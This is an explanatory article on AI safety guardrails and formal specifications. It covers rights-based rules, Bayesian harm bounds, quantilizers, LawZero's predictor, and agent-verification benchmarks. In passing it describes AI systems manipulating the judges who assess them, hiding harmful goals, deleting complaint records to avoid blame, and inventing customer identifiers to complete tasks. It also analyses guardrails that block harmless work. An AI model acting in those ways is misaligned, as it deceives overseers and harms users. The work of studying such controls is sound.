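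### Negative rights

A negative right, such as the right to life or property, protects its holder from interference, while a positive right entitles its holder to something, such as education. In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) propose that all civilian AI systems respect negative rights while pursuing their tasks. They chose these rights because practically every country protects life, physical integrity and property to some extent, and because courts already apply these general terms to particular cases.

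Under the proposed definition, a behaviour complies with human rights if a designated adjudication system would judge that it does. An AI system would learn to predict this judgement from case law, statutes and human feedback, and drop any plan whose predicted risk exceeded a very low threshold. If it were unsure and had no clearly permissible alternative, it would ask a person or refrain from acting.

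Courts weigh most rights against each other in the circumstances of each case, as when privacy conflicts with free speech. Only a few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, always prevail. This weighing lets the law handle exceptions that nobody wrote down, but it makes proof much harder, because a verifier cannot prove what a court would decide unless the world model includes a sound model of the court. A learned predictor of the court's decisions lacks that guarantee, and someone has to measure its error rate. Bajgar and Horenovsky present their proposal as a framing for future technical work. They consider it one of the main open problems that an AI system trained to satisfy the judges might try to manipulate them.

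The proposal is to use a simple formal rule where one is enough to protect a right. For some robots, keeping a minimum distance from people may be enough to prevent injury, if the robot has no other way to hurt anyone. A verifier can check distances, but the rule is conservative and would forbid a robot from handing someone a cup of tea.

### Surgery, vaccination, competition and persuasion

The table applies both candidates to six actions. Most verdicts are inferred from the definitions, not stated by the people who proposed the candidates. A verdict is "correct" if the candidate permits a harmless action or forbids a harmful one.

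| Action | Boundaries without consent clause | Boundaries with consent clause | Negative rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a tumour from an adult who has agreed | Wrongful block | Correct | Correct |
| Vaccinating a baby whose parents have agreed | Wrongful block | Wrongful block | Correct |
| Winning customers with lower prices | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Agreeing with competitors to keep prices high | Missed harm | Missed harm | Missed harm |
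| Persuading a smoker to quit with true, relevant facts | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Drawing a user into conspiracy theories to gain clicks | Missed harm | Missed harm | Missed harm, unless the listed rights cover it |

Whether a specification that protects boundaries is sufficient depends on its purpose, as surgery shows. Dalrymple accepted early on that a system that protects boundaries probably could not stop people dying of cancer, because a cancer grows inside the boundary. It could still protect them from violence and pandemics. Failing to prevent cancer deaths may be tolerable for a system meant only to prevent catastrophe, but a surgical robot under the same rule could do nothing useful. A rule without a consent clause also fails as Dalrymple's Q, because a world that satisfied everything humanity would endorse would surely include operations that patients want.

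A consent clause requires something the verifier can check, such as a signed form. Babies and unconscious patients cannot sign, so the designers have to add rules about parents and emergencies. Courts have long experience with such cases, which is why negative rights handle vaccination better. Each added rule prevents some wrongful blocks but may also allow new harms, for example when a parent signs because a salesman lied.

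A shop that lowers its prices gives customers ordinary information and violates nobody's rights, even if a competing shop has to close. A price-fixing agreement crosses no boundary either. Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge that negative rights do not protect competition and that other constraints would have to. This gap does not count against the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, because a cartel does not threaten humanity's survival, but it matters to a company that lets a general-purpose agent negotiate with suppliers.

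Persuasion is a more serious problem for the hypothesis, since Dai's example of mass manipulation is a catastrophe. True facts and conspiracy videos both arrive through the eyes and ears, so infiltration is zero for both. Under Dalrymple's test, only unprecedented stimuli would violate a boundary. Familiar advertising would not, and neither would offering someone a bad trade because an advertisement has just made them likely to accept it. Dalrymple called this a "weak point" and asked for additional criteria against psychological harm.

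The consent clause does not help, because a manipulated person still makes decisions. Participants in the boundaries discussion noticed the same problem in cells. A cell takes in some viruses through its own machinery, much as it takes in nutrients. It is hard to say why only the virus violates the boundary without mentioning what is good for the cell. Doing the same for people would bring back the human values that the boundary was supposed to replace.

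Rights could in principle do better. Bajgar and Horenovsky mention proposed new rights, including a right to mental integrity and a right to mental security, which would cover not being lied to by AI systems. As an illustration, not as evidence of reliability, they also described the conspiracy-video case to GPT-3, an early large language model, which answered that the case violated the spirit of the right to freedom of thought. A right against lies would still allow manipulation through carefully chosen true statements, and a broad right to mental integrity could forbid the conversation with the smoker. Past judgements would help the predictor only a little, because their defendants were mostly people, companies and governments.

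As another remedy, Dalrymple suggested forbidding autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. Isolated supervisory AIs of roughly human ability would review each proposed action and reject any they could read as a meaningful message. This would stop a superhuman system from sending the conspiracy videos, but also from talking to the smoker. A superhuman surgical robot would need someone else to ask for the patient's consent.

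### What advocates concede

Advocates of guaranteed safe AI have largely given up on applying it to conversation. Ammann does not consider it a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is so open that formally specifying safety "seems intractable". Ammann also considers the approach less suited to domains dominated by chaotic dynamics and to problems that depend on what particular individuals do, unless their differences average out across a large population. Such averaging lets a power company forecast the demand of a million households without knowing when any one of them will boil a kettle, but it doesn't help a chatbot, which talks to one person at a time.

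In the 2024 debate, Dalrymple conceded that AI systems at "ASL-4" and above should influence minds only by achieving agreed goals in the world. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, a scale the AI company Anthropic uses to match precautions to a model's dangers. Less capable chatbots could stay in use under ordinary safeguards, without the guarantee. The advocates therefore do not claim to have found the middle ground for general-purpose assistants. They would keep the most capable systems away from open conversation and look for workable specifications elsewhere.

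Dalrymple gives the example of robots that install solar panels. If the robots may speak only from a fixed list of sentences, a program can check each sentence against the list before a robot says it. Checking the rule against hurting animals requires a world model that allows for a nest under the roof tiles. The rule against irreversible changes to existing structures needs careful wording, because bolting a rail to a roof leaves holes. A strict reading would block most rooftop installations and permit only panels on free-standing frames. The designers could allow holes up to a certain width in places the owner has approved.

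These are ordinary engineering problems because people can measure holes, distances and listed sentences. The script does prevent the robot from helping in some cases. For example, a robot that detects a gas leak cannot warn the residents unless the script includes a sentence for that. Dalrymple claimed only that designers can "likely" specify such tasks without causing paralysis, and he accepted that solar panels would not end the period of acute risk from advanced AI.

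### Generality from many narrow applications

Work on solar panels is only one of the many tasks people want AI to do. Ammann hopes that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range, because the method for producing specifications can be general even if each application is narrow. The idea has a precedent in Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model. As *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* explains, Drexler suggested that superintelligence might take the form of many task-specific systems instead of a single general agent.

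How much value task-specific specifications can cover depends on how value is spread across tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that an economy has a million kinds of task and that the value of each is inversely proportional to its rank, so that the tenth most valuable kind is worth a tenth as much as the first. Specifications for the top 1,000 kinds would then cover 52% of the value, and specifications for the top 10,000 would cover 68%. Each tenfold increase adds about 16 percentage points. Ammann hopes AI will make specifications much cheaper to write. If it made them ten times cheaper, the same budget would pay for ten times as many, but a long tail of rare tasks would remain uncovered. That tail includes much of what people value in a general-purpose assistant, which can take on tasks that nobody has prepared for.

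The calculation also assumes that designers can specify every kind of task if they spend enough. Teaching, therapy, negotiation and management work largely by changing what people think, so making specifications cheaper would not make these tasks possible to specify. Narrow applications can also affect each other. For example, a grid controller may pass its check on the assumption that factories keep their usual hours, while a supply-chain planner passes its own check and moves production to the night. Each proof holds within its own world model, but together the two systems could overload a power line. To rule this out, someone has to build a joint model or allow for a wider range of behaviour in each separate model, which makes the proofs harder.

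In the discussion of Ammann's reply to critics, one commenter strongly expected that the approach would not handle AI systems able to exploit human psychology, unless it amounted to not building them or to restricting them to tasks where people can formally verify that an answer is both sound and unique. If it meant restricting them, the commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work such tasks make up. Ammann's essay says only that suitable domains are more common than one might think.

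Dalrymple's guess of 5 to 12% of GDP is the closest available estimate, but it covers only the very strict method that allows a single answer. The advocates have given no estimate for specifications that accept any harmless answer. To make one, someone would have to go through a representative list of tasks, find those for which a sound world model is realistic, and then subtract the work that would still be wrongly blocked.

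## Setting a limit on the probability of harm

The verifier could not approve good advice about tablets because its model included one possible misreading, however improbable. Designers can instead block only the actions whose probability of harm exceeds a limit. They then have to choose that limit, and the system has to estimate the probability without knowing exactly how the world works.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that makes such estimates while the system runs. Designers treat harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, and they may describe it in ordinary language instead of writing a safety constraint in mathematics. Each candidate theory of the world gives that event a probability. A theory can cover both the facts, such as who reads which files, and what the designers meant by "harm". The guardrail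 needs data that bear on harm, and the paper leaves open how to collect them.

### How a plausible theory blocks an action

The guardrail starts with a list of theories and a prior probability for each. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of theories that predicted the observed data well and lowers the probability of the others. Each theory's updated probability is called its posterior probability.

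Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee averages its estimates of the risk, the majority can outweigh the member who is right. Using the highest estimate avoids this, but then the least credible member can block any action. The guardrail therefore uses the highest estimate among the theories that are plausible enough.

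To find them, it ranks the theories from most to least probable. Write P(iₙ | D) for the posterior probability of the nth theory given the data D. That theory belongs to the plausible set if

P(iₙ | D) ≥ α × [P(i₁ | D) + … + P(iₙ | D)].

To be included in the set, a theory must have a probability at least α times the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. At α = 1, normally only the top theory qualifies, and smaller values admit more. The guardrail blocks an action if any theory in the set gives it a probability of harm above a limit C.

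Suppose the laboratory agent wants to delete a folder, and three theories remain. Under the first, with posterior probability 0.70, nobody uses the folder, and the probability of harm is 0.001. Under the second (0.25), a colleague occasionally looks at it, and the probability of harm is 0.01. Under the third (0.05), another team's software reads it every few months, and the probability of harm is 0.4. The third theory's share of the total probability is 0.05, so it enters the set only when α is 0.05 or less. The second theory's share of the first two theories' combined probability is 0.25/0.95, so it enters when α is about 0.26 or less.

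| α | Theories in the plausible set | Highest harm probability | Decision at C = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | First | 0.001 | Permit |
| 0.1 | First and second | 0.01 | Permit |
| 0.05 | All three | 0.4 | Block |

A guardrail that averaged over the theories would estimate the risk at about 0.023 and permit the deletion. If the posterior probabilities are well calibrated, this estimate is correct on average over many such cases. But if the third theory is true of this laboratory, the guardrail has permitted an action with a 40% chance of destroying data that someone needs.

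Designers therefore choose both C, which determines how much risk they accept, and α, which determines how improbable a theory can be and still block an action. Lowering either one blocks more safe actions and lets fewer harmful ones through.

### The guarantee and its price

Let P(i*) be the prior probability of the true theory, and let δ be the chance of failure that the designers will tolerate. If α is smaller than δ × P(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm does not exceed the highest estimate in the plausible set at any time or in any context (Proposition 4.5 of the paper).

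The proof relies on the true theory having generated the data. Its posterior probability can fall through bad luck, but it rarely falls far. Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse of this probability to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. The chance that such a price ever rises a hundredfold is at most 1%, because otherwise buying the share and waiting would be profitable on average. So the chance that the true theory's probability ever drops below a hundredth of its prior is also at most 1%. As long as it stays above that level and α is below it, the true theory remains in the plausible set, and the highest estimate in the set is at least as high as the true theory's.

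This condition is demanding even in the small example. If the three theories started with equal priors of 1/3, α = 0.05 satisfies the condition only for δ above 0.15, so the guarantee holds with just under 85% confidence. At α = 0.3, the confidence is below 10%. For 99% confidence, α would have to be below 0.0033.

A general-purpose system would need far more than three theories, and each would start with a much smaller prior. With δ = 0.01 and a prior of one in a million on the true theory, α must be below one in a hundred million. Any theory with a probability slightly above that can then block an action by itself. A prior of one in a million may even be optimistic. Under a common type of prior, which halves with every additional bit needed to write the theory down, a theory with that prior is 20 bits long, less than three letters of ordinary text.

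An AI can remain useful under a tiny α when the data keep counting against the overcautious theories. Suppose each week of disk logs is half as likely under the third theory as under the other two. After 23 weeks, the third theory's probability will have fallen from 0.05 to below one in a hundred million, too low to block the deletion.

Some theories never become less credible in this way. For example, a theory might match the truth about everything the laboratory has seen but also predict that deleting a folder of more than two terabytes corrupts the whole disk. If nobody has deleted such a folder, no log contains evidence against the theory. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem. They ask whether anyone can bound how much a guardrail overestimates harm, and how much this hampers the agent, given that some simple theories may predict harm from harmless actions no matter how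 much data there is.

Proposition 4.5 gives no such bound, because it limits errors in only one direction. A guardrail that put the risk of every action at 100% would satisfy the inequality perfectly. A statistical certificate for guardrails on tool-using agents has the same weakness, since a guardrail may meet it by blocking everything, as Ray (2026) notes in *What Can Be Enforced?*

Another reason to keep α small is that no data can separate some theories. For example, in one theory the harm variable means that harm has occurred, and in another it means that someone has recorded harm. The two fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate. An agent could then avoid blame by deleting complaints about lost files. If α is small enough, both theories are likely to stay in the plausible set, and if the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block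 the agent's first attempt to tamper. A larger α might exclude that theory.

### An experiment with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten known features, each present or absent, and a hidden vector determines which features add to the reward. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible vectors as equally likely and learns from noisy rewards. If a reward exceeds a set threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. Otherwise, the episode ends after 25 steps or when the guardrail rejects every arm.

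They ran 10,000 episodes and compared four guardrails at several values of C:

- One used the plausible set and Proposition 4.5.
- Another followed a simpler rule, which takes the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. The proof behind this rule assumes independent data from a fixed source, which this experiment does not provide.
- A third averaged the harm probability over all the theories.
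- The last "cheated" by using the true theory.

With α near 0, the plausible-set guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. It did so even at the larger values of C, because the highest estimate in a large set tends to be far above the true risk. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. Reward rose with the extra risk up to a point, but at C = 0.1 and high α, explosions ended episodes early so often that reward fell. The simpler rule was about as conservative as the plausible set with a low α.

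At middling values of α, the plausible-set guardrail performed much like the averaging one, sometimes doing worse on both reward and explosions and sometimes better on both. The theorem may give no guarantee at these settings. Each vector has a prior of 1/1,024, so the condition fails for every δ once α exceeds about 0.001, and 99% confidence requires an α below about 0.00001. In a separate test without a guardrail, when α was large, the highest estimate exceeded the true risk much more often than the theorem requires, mostly because it overestimated the risk of fairly safe arms. For arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, it was usually too low.

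The results for the cheating guardrail, which has perfect knowledge, show how much of the problem comes from ignorance. It had almost no explosions when C was small enough, and it generally earned more than the averaging guardrail. Knowing more therefore improved the trade-off between safety and reward, while changing α mostly gave up some of one for more of the other. But a loose limit was unsafe even with perfect knowledge. At C = 0.1 the cheating guardrail also had many explosions, because an agent that takes a 10% risk of an explosion 25 times has a 93% chance of at least one.

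The same arithmetic applies to an agent that works for months. To keep the total risk over 10,000 risky actions below 1%, C would have to be about one in a million, and few estimates of real-world risk are that precise.

The slot machine experiment penalizes cautious guardrails unusually heavily because the arms with the highest rewards are also the most likely to explode. Bengio and colleagues deliberately chose this design to imitate cases where profit conflicts with safety. A laboratory agent whose most useful actions are mostly harmless could lose less usefulness to such a guardrail. In another respect the experiment is too easy, because the true theory is always among the 1,024 candidates and the computer can update the probability of every one. Calculating the posterior is difficult for realistic theories, and finding the plausible set is even harder.

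### Asking a mentor

Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour as a possible remedy for overcaution. The idea comes from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), which defines an agent that ranks its world models by posterior probability and keeps the top ones until they cover more than a fraction β of the total. The agent finds each plan's lowest expected reward under any of these models, then chooses the plan for which this reward is highest. A β closer to 1 makes the agent more pessimistic.

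Pessimism alone would discourage the agent from trying anything new. So at each step the agent also estimates the reward it would expect if the mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe, chose the action. It bases this estimate on one world model and one model of the mentor, each drawn at random in proportion to its posterior probability. If the estimate exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, the mentor acts. The mentor also acts whenever the agent's worst case is zero for every plan. A guardrail would block every action in that situation, but here the mentor can continue the work.

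Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of consulting the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that if an event within a broad class has never happened before, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. Designers do not need to define the event or even think of it.

The safety proof uses the same kind of model that makes guardrails overcautious. For each event E, the agent's list includes a model that matches the real world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until then, no observation can distinguish this model from the truth. If β is high enough, the model stays among those the agent considers, so any plan that causes E has a worst case of zero.

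The proof applies equally to unprecedented events that would be good. An agent that has never seen anyone email a chemist about a drifting thermometer may treat sending that email as it would treat a catastrophe. The mentor can correct this by sending such an email once. If the agent then observes any reward above zero, this refutes the model that predicted zero reward, and the agent can consider sending similar emails itself. Every new kind of help may need such a demonstration, and the mentor has to be competent to give it. The safety result rules out a catastrophe only if the mentor would never cause it, though the mentor need not recognise the danger.

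This agent needs extreme settings too. Its chance of being the first to cause E is at most (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the prior probability of the true model and c is the zero-reward model's prior probability divided by w. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, keeping this chance below 1% requires the agent to consider models that cover all but one part in 100 billion of its probability.

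Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period in which only the mentor acts would help, because the posterior at the end of it becomes the agent's new prior. If the true model had reached a probability of 0.5 by then, the agent could leave out five parts in a million, and the α of the 2024 guardrail could rise from below one in a hundred million to just under 0.005. But designers cannot confirm that the true model has reached this probability, because they do not know which model is true.

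Cohen and Hutter's agent is an idealisation that no computer could run with a realistic set of models. They prove that the agent will eventually match its mentor, but do not show how many steps this will take. In general environments nobody can bound the total loss, because one early mistake may be irreversible.

Later work obtains stronger results with stronger assumptions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) gives an algorithm that avoids catastrophe with high probability without Bayesian inference. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, let the agent apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. They prove that both the number of questions and the regret (the reward lost compared with a reference policy) grow more slowly than the number of steps. If the questions grew with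 the square root of the steps, the agent would ask a person for help 100 times in the first 10,000 steps (1%) and 1,000 times in the first million (0.1%). The result covers environments with irreversible mistakes, but it depends on how well similarity between situations predicts what is safe.

### Choosing from the top of a trusted distribution

A quantilizer limits harm without estimating its probability. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a paper summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). The designers choose a distribution of actions they trust, such as how often a human technician would take each action. The system ranks these actions by how well they do the task and picks at random from the top fraction q.

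Picking from the top tenth makes each action at most ten times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, so the expected harm is also at most ten times as high. This holds however harm is measured, even if no one has defined it. More generally, picking from the top fraction q limits expected harm to 1/q times its level under the trusted distribution. Taylor also proved that quantilizing achieves the highest expected utility of any strategy that guarantees this limit for every measure of harm.

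The loose rule from the earlier example permits 20 harmful actions among 9,821. Under this rule, an agent that carries out the best of 1,000 random candidates does harm 87% of the time. A quantilizer does harm 2% of the time if it picks from the top tenth of all 9,821, and 20% of the time if it picks from the top hundredth. Both quantilizer figures equal the bound because every harmful action in this example is near the top of the ranking.

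The same limit applies to unusual help. If a technician would send the thermometer email in one of every 1,000 choices, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 sends it at most once in 100 choices, however valuable it is. A smaller q raises the limit on both unusual help and unusual harm. The guarantee also depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If technicians themselves cause a disaster once in 10,000 choices, the bound at q = 0.01 is one in 100.

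Quantilizers are also weak on long tasks, and MIRI notes that ordinary ones behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes ten decisions separately at q = 0.1, a particular sequence of ten actions can become up to ten billion times as likely as it was under the base distribution. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* later generalised the method to sequences of decisions and gave an efficient algorithm, but someone still has to supply a trustworthy distribution over long courses of action. For research that no human has done before, such a distribution may not exist.

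### LawZero's claim that accuracy and safety do not conflict

Yoshua Bengio is now scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing a system called Scientist AI. Its central part is a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) argues that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. LawZero's accompanying announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), concludes that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety".

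This claim concerns a worry many researchers share, that a more capable system will also be better at deceiving people to pursue goals its designers never intended. LawZero's design tries to avoid this in two ways. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the predictor learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them. Training also rewards the predictor only for how closely its answers match what the evidence supports, never for their effects. A predictor with a hidden goal of causing serious harm would have to understate risks in a coordinated way across many answers, and training for accuracy discourages each understatement because it is inaccurate.

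The paper's main theorem bounds the probability that training yields a dangerous predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among predictors with similar errors, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase this share. If the share were one in a billion and the factor 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly, but they argue that the share is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users only if the predictor misjudges 100 messages to each of them. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem does not assume independence, but this figure depends on it heavily. If a single blind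 spot caused all 10,000 errors, the share could be as high as one in 100.

The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or agents built on top of the predictor. It also does not show that the available data are enough to recognise a given hazard.

Even with an accurate predictor, someone has to decide which actions to block. Suppose a perfectly calibrated predictor gives a 2.3% probability that deleting a certain kind of folder will destroy data someone needs. About 23 of every 1,000 such deletions will be harmful. A limit of 1% blocks all 1,000, including about 977 harmless ones, while a limit of 5% permits them all, including the harmful ones. Without more information about the folders, the predictor can't distinguish the harmful deletions from the harmless ones, so someone has to decide how many harmless deletions to block in order to prevent one harmful one.

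LawZero's design includes such a limit. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates the probability of harm from releasing it and from withholding it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds the answer.

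The formal version compares log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability of harm. If the risk without an answer were 1%, the toxin answer would raise the log-odds by about 3.7. The system withholds any answer that raises them by a chosen limit or more. The paper also calls this limit α, but it is unrelated to the α that defines the plausible set. The estimate comes from one predictor trained to approximate the posterior, so it resembles the average over theories rather than the highest plausible estimate. In the example with three theories, it would be 2.3% rather than 40%. Designers who want extra caution have to set the limit lower.

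Measuring risk in log-odds also affects which answers the system withholds. A limit of 0.1 lets an answer multiply the odds of harm by at most about 1.1. If the probability of harm is 50% without the answer, the answer may raise it to 52.5%. If the probability is one in 10,000, an answer that raises it to two in 10,000 exceeds the limit, although the added risk is 250 times smaller. The rule is therefore stricter about rare harms than common ones, which may suit designers who care mostly about catastrophes but suits a general-purpose assistant less well.

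Designers must also set a second limit, for the whole period of use, because many individually acceptable answers can add up to a serious risk. Bengio and colleagues call this a normative choice. A stricter overall limit counts more predictors as dangerous, which can weaken the theorem's bound, and they present their framework as "describing (rather than attempting to resolve) this tradeoff". They also have to assume that an ideally honest predictor would stay within the overall limit. Suppose the designers allowed the odds of harm to double over 10,000 answers. If increases in log-odds simply added up, which the paper does not prove, each answer could raise the odds by only 0.007%. The system would then withhold many harmless answers that bear even slightly on the harm.

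In the discussion above, withholding an answer counts as the safe choice, but someone who asks whether their chest pain could be a heart attack may be harmed if the system does not reply. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis of the limit.

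## What assistants lose when rules are enforced

Many assistants now act by calling software tools, for example to change a booking or edit a file. When a checker wrongly blocks a call, little work is lost if the assistant can finish the task another way.

Suppose a checker wrongly blocks 2% of steps at random. If a single block ends the task, a 50-step task gets through with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If the agent recovers from nine blocks in ten, only one step in 500 ends the task, and about 90% of tasks get through. In general, the probability is

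[1 − b(1 − r)]ⁿ

where b is the wrongful-block rate, r is the share of blocks from which the agent recovers, and n is the number of steps. Raising r from zero to 90% helps exactly as much as cutting the wrongful-block rate to a tenth. An agent that recovers from only one block in five finishes about 45% of its 50-step tasks.

Two research groups tested enforcement on customer-service agents in 2026. One found that the agents almost never completed a task safely, while the other reported no violations and more completed tasks than any rival method.

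### An agent that checks itself

The benchmark τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline and an online shop. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has tools for looking up and changing orders. A written policy requires the agent to take certain steps first, such as verifying the customer's identity. A task counts as complete if the company's database ends up in the right state, which sometimes requires the agent to refuse a refund.

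Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, ran 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks three times each, using two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. They compared three designs:

- In the baseline, the model calls tools directly.
- In Triad, the same model plans the next step, proposes an action and then acts as verifier, judging whether the action is acceptable.
- Triad-Safety works the same way but also gives the verifier the policy's rules.

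The verifier is a prompted language model, so its verdicts are not proofs. When it rejects an action, the assistant receives the objection and tries again. After three rejections in one turn, the last proposal goes through anyway.

An audit script then searched the logs for three kinds of violation: changing data before verifying the customer's identity, making an irreversible transaction without the customer's explicit agreement, and using invented data such as a made-up customer identifier. A task counts as a safe success if the agent completes it without any of these violations.

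The verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant proposals, but safe success stayed below 5% in most settings.

| Model and domain | Completed, baseline | Completed, Triad-Safety | Safe success, baseline | Safe success, Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
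| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Safe success was already between 0% and 2.6% without a verifier, so enforcement did not cause the low rate. Enforcement also had little effect on the number of completed tasks, but it clearly increased computation. The two designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as the baseline. This overhead is part of what Sah and colleagues call the verifier tax.

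They also report low recovery rates. When something blocked the agent at least once, it completed the task in at most about a quarter of runs. But the agents did little better when nothing went wrong. They completed the task in 21.3% of runs without any rejection or tool error, 18.7% of runs with rejections only, and 7.7% of runs with both. More attempts would hardly have helped, because only 28 runs reached the third rejection, and in those the verifier's reason was the same each time.

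A verifier can catch 94% of bad proposals and still leave almost no safe runs if the auditors apply different rules, which seems to have happened here. Invented or untraceable identifiers appeared in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. In one baseline run, the customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up an account under a made-up name and postcode. The lookup worked, and the benchmark counted the task as complete. The verifier would probably have approved this lookup, because it was instructed to approve all lookups, which an agent needs to identify the customer.

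Sah and colleagues propose closing this gap with ordinary code that rejects any identifier the agent did not obtain earlier in the session. Such a rule is easy to check because it concerns where data came from, so no one has to judge what the agent meant.

### A plan proved before the first tool call

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, start from rules of this checkable kind. One airline rule says that an agent may cancel a reservation only after confirming that the customer has not yet flown any part of it. In logic, it reads

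∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: No-Flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.result = true

Every call c that cancels a reservation must come after a call c′ that checked the same reservation and found no flown segments. Here, rid is the reservation number and ≺ means "came before". Everything in the rule appears in the log of tool calls, so a program can decide whether the agent has complied.

Before acting, the agent writes its plan as a small program with steps and branches. Suppose the plan is to look up the reservation, calculate how long ago the customer booked it, and cancel it if that was within 24 hours. SOTERIA translates the plan and the rules into the language of Dafny, an automatic program verifier, which tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys every rule. On the path that ends in a cancellation, the simulated log contains no check for flown segments, so the proof fails. The planner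 receives the broken rule and has up to eight retries to repair the plan.

Dafny also checks that each tool will receive valid inputs and that the plan cannot get stuck halfway. To make the proofs easier, He and colleagues supply a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations. In one test, 65 of 68 plans passed verification with the library, compared with 38 of 60 without it.

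Some plans never fully pass, and a language model may depart from a plan that did. A runtime monitor therefore checks each proposed call against the log so far and blocks any call that would break a rule. For example, if the agent tries to cancel before checking for flown segments, the monitor blocks the call and returns an instruction to check first. Once the agent has done so, it can try again and the cancellation goes through. The agent can always see the remaining steps of its plan, which helps it find another route when the monitor blocks a call.

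SOTERIA can also run in a stricter mode that permits only the calls in the plan. Suppose a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another. If the agent does the lookup just before the cancellation, strict mode blocks it because the plan allows only a cancellation at that point. Normal mode permits the lookup because it breaks no rule.

He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, which involve files, documents and terminal commands. SOTERIA reached 100% conformance with the written rules for every model, while the best result for any other method was 93%. Its success rate, the share of tasks completed without breaking a rule, exceeded that of the best alternative by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark.

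| Model and benchmark | Unguarded, all completed tasks | Unguarded, no rule broken | SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 48.0% | 34.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, retail | 27.2% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Toolathlon | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.6% |

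### Why the results differ

The models account for part of the difference. Without guards, GPT-OSS-20B completed 22.7% of its airline tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 64% of a similar set. A model that usually fails even when none of its actions are blocked is unlikely to succeed after a block. Sah and colleagues say that much larger models may recover differently.

SOTERIA also gives the agent more help. Both systems explain why they rejected an action, but SOTERIA's agent also has a plan, which has usually passed a proof, so it can often see a permitted way to finish. This raises r in the formula above.

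The two groups also counted different things as violations. The audit in *The Verifier Tax* checked for the customer's explicit agreement before an irreversible transaction. None of SOTERIA's 98 rules requires this, probably because they describe tool calls and the customer agrees in conversation. SOTERIA's agent must look up a user by email address or by name and postcode before changing a retail order, but the rule does not restrict where those details come from. An agent that guessed a name could therefore satisfy SOTERIA's identity rule and fail the other audit. So 100% conformance in one study cannot be compared directly with near-zero safe success in the other.

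### Whether safety and usefulness have to conflict

He and colleagues conclude that "safety and utility need not be traded off". Their best evidence comes from airline tests in which they added SOTERIA's components one at a time. When they added the monitor to an agent that already had verified plans, violations by GPT-5.4-mini fell from 12 to zero, and its completion rate, which includes tasks completed with violations, rose from 54% to 60%. For Gemini 3 Flash, violations fell from 22 to zero and completion stayed at 62%. Enforcing the rules therefore did not reduce the total number of tasks either agent completed, though with 50 tasks per model, a six-point difference is only three tasks.

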